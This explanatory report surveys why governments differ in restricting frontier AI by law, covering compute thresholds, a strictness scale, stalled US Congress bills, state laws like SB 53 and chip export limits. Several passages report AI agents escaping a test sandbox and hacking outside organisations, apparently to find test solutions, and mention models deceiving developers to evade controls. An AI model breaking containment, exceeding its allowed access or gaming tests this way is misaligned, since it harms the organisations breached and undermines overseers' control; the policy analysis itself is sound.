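# Why countries differ in their willingness to restrict advanced AI by law

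## What counts as legislating against advanced AI?

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, administrative rules and voluntary agreements meant to influence the companies that build the most capable models. They deal with largely the same companies and models, but their rules differ widely. The European Union (EU) and some US states have put binding duties on developers. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. China uses licensing and export rules, and the United Kingdom had produced inquiries and draft bills by early December 2026. Explaining these differences requires a clear definition of a restriction, because people use "AI law" for anything from a rule on faked nude images to a ban on building machines more capable than humans.

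### Frontier AI, host states and compute thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that train them. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks and build into many products. A model can stop being frontier AI as more capable models appear. A host state is a state where at least one frontier developer is based. The United States is an example, as is California, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

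A legislature that wants to bind only the frontier has to specify which models it means. One common device is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations that went into training a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A standard approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. The six reflects how training works: for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

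6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A bill now before the US Congress would trigger a pause on development at 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A model requiring 9 × 10²⁴ operations would fall just short of that threshold. Doubling its parameters would raise the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the pause would apply.

This number is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures an input, and better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The sum above also leaves out later rounds of training unless the law tells developers to include them. A law could instead define a forbidden system by what it can do, but that is hard to measure. In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed an ordinance against superintelligence. In Indiana Public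 Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), the law professor Fred Cate compared it to a ban on drugs that are "too strong", under which nobody would know which drugs were banned.

### Four levels of strictness

Laws on frontier AI vary in how much they demand of a developer. A scale of four levels captures most of the variation:

1. a duty to disclose information about models and safety practices;
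2. a duty to undergo an outside audit;
3. a state power to block or withdraw a model;
4. limits or a ban on development itself.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a level 1 law. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. This disclosure duty lets outsiders read a company's protocols but does not require anyone outside the company to test whether they work.

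Level 2 adds that test. The EU's AI Act contains a form of it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, can request technical documentation and run its own evaluations. This is weaker in one respect than a standing duty, because the Office chooses when to use these powers. Some members of the US Congress want continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, which would remove that choice. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists this among the leading proposals in Congress.

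The AI Act also reaches level 3. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A licensing rule is a stricter form of level 3 because the developer must obtain approval before release, whereas under these powers the regulator has to decide to intervene.

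The clearest level 4 text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The sponsors' definition also covers any system with sufficient capabilities "to destroy or disempower humanity" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The bill would ban anyone from developing such a system and pause the training of other advanced models until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

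The Bloomington ordinance belongs at level 3 rather than level 4. Its supporters called it the first law in history to ban superintelligence, but the text quoted in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, prohibits only distribution and deployment within the city. A company could build a superintelligence elsewhere without breaking the ordinance.

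### Why laws on deepfakes and hiring software fall outside the scale

Most AI laws regulate particular uses of AI. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Colorado's AI Act addresses discrimination by algorithms in decisions about hiring, housing and medical care. Neither law changes what a frontier developer may train, how powerful the model may be, or what the developer must show before releasing it. An employer could comply with a hiring law by switching software, and the developer would not have to change anything.

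A few laws are borderline cases. California requires the makers of widely used generative AI tools to offer watermarking and detection. This places a duty on developers, but the duty concerns labelling outputs, and it would be the same for a weak image generator as for a very capable one with as many users. A restriction on frontier development, by contrast, applies because of what the model can do, or because of the compute used as a proxy for its capability.

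A single statute can regulate both advanced models and everyday uses of AI. On the day the European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, other parts of the EU's AI Act began to require labels on deepfakes and notices telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Only the Act's provisions on advanced models, which require providers to address risks such as loss of control and chemical or biological attack, count as legislating against advanced AI.

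### Statements, statutes, enforcement and promises

Willingness here means how likely a government and legislature are to enact a given level of restriction. Public statements are poor evidence of it. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", but he may have meant just AI in general, because in the same speech he announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. The lawmakers' request shows that a ban has support, but not that a majority would vote for it.

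A country's willingness to restrict advanced AI should be measured by the laws it enacts, and few proposals become law. The Sanders and Casar bills (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) were still in committee when Landes described them after the November midterm elections.

Enforcement depends on regulatory capacity, which is the staff, expertise, budget, legal powers and access to models that a state needs to apply a law. In the EU, duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them for another year (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office shortly before its powers took effect, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Bloomington is an extreme case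 of passing a law without enforcing it. Dave Rollo, the councillor who wrote the ordinance, told Indiana Public Media that the city cannot currently enforce it and that he hopes hundreds of cities will copy it to put pressure on higher levels of government.

A state can also act against an AI developer without passing a new law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the escape of its AI agents from a test environment. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations. If the state wins, it will have penalized a frontier developer under general business law, which would reveal little about whether legislators would vote for a new restriction.

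Companies also accept some obligations voluntarily. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. This resembles level 2, but the accord is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 likewise set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a mixed case. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Meta has not, but the code is only a way to show compliance with duties that bind Meta anyway.

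### Why the number of AI laws misleads

Counting laws would be a convenient way to measure willingness. The best-known count, in Stanford HAI's AI Index, uses data for the Group of Twenty (G20) economies from Digital Policy Alert, a legislation tracker. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains that the method combines automated searches for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" with AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks. The count includes only enacted laws, and each counts once, however many provisions on AI it contains.

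By this measure the United States leads the G20, with 25 laws between 2016 and 2025. South Korea follows with 17, and Japan, France and Italy have 9 or 10 each. Yet Congress has passed no law restricting frontier AI. Stanford HAI's examples of recent legislation include the Take It Down Act in the United States and an act to promote AI research and use in Japan. The country ranking does not list the EU separately, although its AI Act gives regulators a level 3 power. China appears to have only one law, but the same publication records that Chinese regulators issued mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025. A count of bills passed by legislatures tends to miss states that govern through administrative rules.

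Counts for the American states have similar problems. Stanford HAI counted 150 state laws in 2025, including only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 from that year's sessions, in 38 states, according to MeriTalk's *AI Civil Rights Act Returns as GOP Weighs Another Moratorium*. The totals differ because the two bodies count differently. They also combine laws with opposite aims, which a simple tally would count equally. Montana's Right to Compute Act, one of the state measures that Stanford HAI highlights, limits the government's power to restrict the use of computing resources, while SB 53 puts new duties on developers.

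Stanford HAI warns that the number of AI laws does not measure their significance. The figures do show that legislators everywhere pay more attention to AI than they did in 2016, when the G20 had no such laws. The highest level at which a jurisdiction has enacted a binding provision is better evidence of its willingness to restrict frontier AI.

### The incidents of 2026 and the developers' calls for a slower pace

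Much of the legislation now under discussion responds to incidents in the past few months in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) accessed real computer systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over five days and concluded that the agents were apparently looking for the test's reference solutions. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, Meta reported one such case and Google three. Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public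 portal for health statistics in June, and OpenAI found that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Critics blame security lapses at the companies, with some justification, since several of the agents were doing hacking exercises when they escaped and the same contractor, Irregular, was running both the Meta and the Google tests. The incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of agents pursuing their own plans, but a law could address poor containment too.

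Some developers have since asked for a slower pace. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the argument, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote that "Dario is right", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in late September and delayed the release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press noted in December that it is much less clear how much binding oversight the companies would accept. An executive can want everyone to slow down and still oppose a particular statute, especially one that binds his own company but not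 a foreign rival.

### Three possible causes

Governments learned of most of these incidents within the same few months, so differences in information probably don't explain why their laws differ, but three other causes might.

Regulatory capacity is one possible explanation for the differences between countries. A government without engineers, money or access to models may see no point in passing a law it cannot apply, or may pass one for show. If capacity matters most, stricter laws should appear where regulators are strongest.

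Another explanation is political incentives, meaning what politicians stand to gain or lose by acting. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing "too fast". But a popular bill can fail if a person or body whose agreement it needs (a "veto player") refuses. On this account, restrictions should depend on elections, public pressure and the number of veto players.

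The third possible explanation is a state's position in the AI industry. A state that hosts a frontier developer has direct legal authority over the developer's offices, staff and computers, but it could lose investment, tax revenue and strategic advantage by restricting it. A state without a frontier developer has less to lose, but often controls little beyond access to its own market. If industry position is the deciding factor, we would expect host states to stay at the lower levels of the scale even when their voters and regulators would support stricter laws.

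## Why has the US Congress not passed a frontier AI law?

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules for frontier developers since at least 2025, but by early December 2026 they had enacted none. Opponents can block a bill at several stages, because it normally has to clear a committee, win a majority in the House of Representatives and 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, but Donald Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation, remains president.

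### Committees and the House floor

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. House rules send a bill to every committee with authority over its subjects. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this one would have gone to as many as eight, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 smaller bills. Those on research and technology cleared the Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November.

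Leaders of the majority party decide which bills the whole House votes on. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House then had only one week of work left before a break that lasted until after the elections. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

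Efforts to pass a frontier AI law will start again in a House with a Democratic majority. Democrats won at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is likely to become Speaker. That should remove the obstacle on the House floor, but it is still unsettled who will write the bill. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December.

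Schumer's earlier attempt at AI legislation began in 2023, when, as majority leader, he organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards. They blame the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Democrats held the Senate and the presidency at the time, but not the House, and this was not enough to produce a law. The mood among committee leaders has changed since then. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that includes federal safety standards and independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

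### How many Republicans a bill would need

Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate. A minority of 41 can therefore block a bill by refusing to let the debate end, a tactic known as the filibuster. If the president vetoes a bill that has passed both chambers, Congress can still enact it with two-thirds of the votes in each, which means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and assuming that all of them vote together, the number of Republicans needed is:

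- to end debate in the Senate: 60 − 56 = 4
- to override a veto in the House: 290 − 259 = 31
- to override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

The House count leaves three seats open. If Democrats took all three, they would need 28 Republicans there instead of 31.

The filibuster can stop even a very popular bill. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which deals with who pays for the grid upgrades data centres need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, three short of the 60 required, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). In January Republicans will be the ones who can use the filibuster.

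Finding four Republican senators looks feasible. Josh Hawley of Missouri has already co-written a stricter bill than most Democrats were proposing at the time. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, his 2025 proposal with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin also names John Kennedy of Louisiana as a leader on the issue and thinks 60 votes are probably within reach. Wiblin wants strong AI legislation, so he may be too optimistic.

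Overriding a veto would be much harder, because about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators would have to vote against a president of their own party. Wiblin thinks that, at today's level of concern, sponsors could win those votes only by weakening the rules until they were of little use. He sees better chances for narrow measures, such as protecting whistleblowers or requiring companies to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

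The decisive obstacles so far have been committees and a House leadership in no hurry to act. No frontier AI bill has got far enough to be blocked by a filibuster or a veto. A likely veto can still matter in committee, because chairs have less reason to spend months on a bill they expect the president to reject.

### Five proposals compared

Five proposals show what Congress might pass. The original FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated privately to lawmakers came first. A revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed in November or early December 2026. All five give the main role to the Department of Commerce, but they differ in who tests the models, how the government can stop a model, and what happens to state laws.

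| Proposal | Highest level of strictness | Who tests | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original (July 2026) | 3 | Private organisations with a federal licence | Emergency order by the commerce secretary | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (November 2026) | 3 | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive |
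| SAFE AI Act, draft | 3, with a power that reaches 4 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block release | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | 3, as a licence | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Stronger laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | 2, with a narrow form of 3 | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a federal court | No state frontier laws |

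The original FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private organisations to check developers' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power to stop internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI's own test, before any release. The under secretary would have 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, including those for licensing the private organisations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

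Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it remains the least prescriptive of the three newer bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer would have to write a safety plan and let others check it, but the government would not decide how safe a model has to be.

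The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal standards. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre in the Department of Commerce, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the only one of the five that reaches level 4, although CAISI would not have to use this power.

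The draft's main weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in July 2027, those provisions would start in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. Until then, the emergency power would belong to a commerce secretary who answers to a president opposed to regulation.

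Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, the stricter form of level 3. If officials did nothing, a developer could not release a new model, whereas under FRONTIER the developer could. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for placing "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (Schiff 2026).

Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. It could do so only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). The judge would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the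 developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not issuing an order. Evaluators could certify themselves, which would let developers shop for the least demanding one. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

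Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new outline that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The outline also includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The October draft is still the better guide to what Anthropic would accept in law, because bill text commits a company to more than an outline in a blog post does.

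A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), could advance sooner. Introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, it would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January. As written, the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. It covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

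### The fight over preemption

Supporters of a federal AI law disagree about whether it should override, or preempt, state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI without creating federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. Democratic senators said the order would withhold federal funds from states with AI safeguards, and in March 2026 they introduced a bill to repeal it, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, so the White House also asked Congress to override them, arguing that a "patchwork of conflicting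 state laws" would undermine American innovation and leadership in AI.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have limited states' powers in exchange for federal duties on developers. It would have overridden state laws on the development of models for three years but left alone state laws on how people use them. Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat to support preemption before he persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had influenced her, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

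*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two large industry associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, objected to its preemption clause. The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In July, the FRONTIER Act kept a version of the draft's trade, which offered federal standards in exchange for preemption of state law. Scott Peters, one of the act's Democratic sponsors, defended it as a source of "clear, uniform" standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

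By December all three of the newer bills made federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The summer's incidents probably contributed to this. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other advocacy groups cited the incidents in a letter urging the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Supporters of regulation also had more to lose from preemption, because California, New York and Illinois now had frontier laws.

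The elections also changed the bargaining. While Republicans controlled the House, a Democrat who wanted a frontier law needed a Republican partner and had to accept preemption to get one. From January, Democrats can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. Trahan published her revised version on 19 November without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats may still have to accept preemption of state laws to win the four Republican votes they need in the Senate, or to win White House support. Companies would also gain less from a federal law that left stronger state laws in place, because much of the benefit to them would come from uniform rules. But not all Republicans want preemption, as the vote of 99 to 1 showed. Maloy praised the SAFE AI Act because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline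 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that lawmakers had not agreed on preemption by 4 December.

### The White House's case and its accord

The Trump administration opposes binding rules because it wants economic growth and fears falling behind China. Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and believes it drives the stock market. When several AI executives called for a slower pace in September, he answered that strong regulation would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March, the White House asked for action on children's safety, electricity costs, copyright and censorship.

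The argument about China is strongest against level 4 limits, which would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. It is weaker against disclosure and audits, which take staff time but don't stop a company from training its next model. Schiff argues that competition is a reason to pass a law, because a company that puts safety first falls behind unless its competitors have to do the same (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). But the same reasoning applies between countries, where it supports the administration's worry about acting alone.

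In place of a law, Trump has an accord that he signed with six companies in September and described as "morally binding". A task force he announced in October, the "Super Intelligence Force", now oversees it. Its officials met the companies in early December and agreed on deadlines, which Reuters reported from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

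These dates come much sooner than the bills could achieve anything, which is an advantage while models improve this quickly. But the dates are only promises, so a company can miss one without breaking the law. The accord also has nothing like the FRONTIER Act's federal licence for auditors.

### How voluntary is pre-release testing?

The administration also reviews frontier models before their release. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, made this review voluntary and stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, including one by the Commerce Department ten days after the order, together amount to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the MONITOR Act's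 licences as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

In August, five Democratic senators criticized the Trump administration's "haphazard" responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). In a letter, they asked which legal powers the administration would use to restrict access to models, whether it would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and which officials make these decisions.

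These critics are political opponents of the administration or supporters of stricter laws, so they may exaggerate. Anthropic's draft bill is stronger evidence because the company has gone through the process. The draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and would require Commerce to go to court first. A company would have little reason to ask for such protection if it could simply decline the review.

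In practice, the review probably works like a level 3 power over at least some models, but it has a weaker legal basis than a statute would provide, and a later administration could drop it. The review also shows that Trump's administration, despite his opposition to AI laws, has been willing to restrict models it considers a security risk, as long as it keeps the discretion to decide when.

### Why limits on chip exports have an easier route

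Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and the United States uses export controls to limit which chips China can buy. In December 2025 the administration loosened these controls and agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped. Some senior Republicans objected. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to make Congress review licences for such sales, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*.

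Members of both parties pushed to add chip limits to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. A revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar Chinese buyers from purchasing the most powerful chips or using them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and Jeffries support putting chip restrictions in the final bill, but lawmakers were still circulating possible wording on 1 December.

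Putting an AI provision in the defence bill avoids several of the obstacles that a separate AI bill faces. Congress treats the defence bill as legislation that has to pass every year, so a provision inside it does not need its own slot on the House floor or its own 60 votes in the Senate. A president who dislikes one part has to accept it or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill at the end of 2020, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term.

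Restricting chip exports is also politically easier than restricting American AI developers. Rivalry with China is the main argument against restricting developers, but it supports restricting chip exports. Export limits would burden chip makers and Chinese buyers, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face no new duties and might find chips easier to buy. The Commerce Department already licenses exports, so Congress does not have to create a regulator. States do not set export policy, so there is no dispute over preempting state law.

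Sponsors of a frontier AI bill could also try attaching it to must-pass legislation, which Wiblin suggests as one way around a veto. But party leaders have a large say over what goes into these bills. Johnson and Jeffries agree about chips for China but have no comparable agreement about audits or licences for American developers.

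## Why have US states passed laws that Congress has not?

While frontier AI bills stalled in Congress, three states enacted their own. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. California's law is the hardest to explain if governments protect the industries they host, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. California still legislated first, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill.

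### From the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

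In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem. The duties changed much more. SB 53 left out the shutdown capability, the compulsory audit and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and kept mainly duties to disclose and report. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes.

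Newsom also had expert backing for the second bill. After the veto he set up a working group on frontier models, which emphasised transparency and reporting in its final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, then amended SB 53 to include the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

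### What the laws require

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the people who audit AI systems. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the three laws on developers use the same thresholds. They define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

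| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | 1 |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Frontier developers | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; register every two years | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | 1 |
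| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | As in New York, but register every year; annual outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | 2 |
| SB 813 (California) | Auditors who want state recognition | Show expertise and independence; report every year | Loss of recognition | State criteria due by January 2028 | None |
| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone auditing AI for compliance with state law | Register; follow rules on independence and reporting | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 | None |

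SB 53 lets each company decide most of the content of its safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it protects model weights from theft. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must then follow them, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety policy mostly risked bad publicity. A developer can still loosen its policy, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

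SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that none of the incidents disclosed so far had reached that scale, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the law. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

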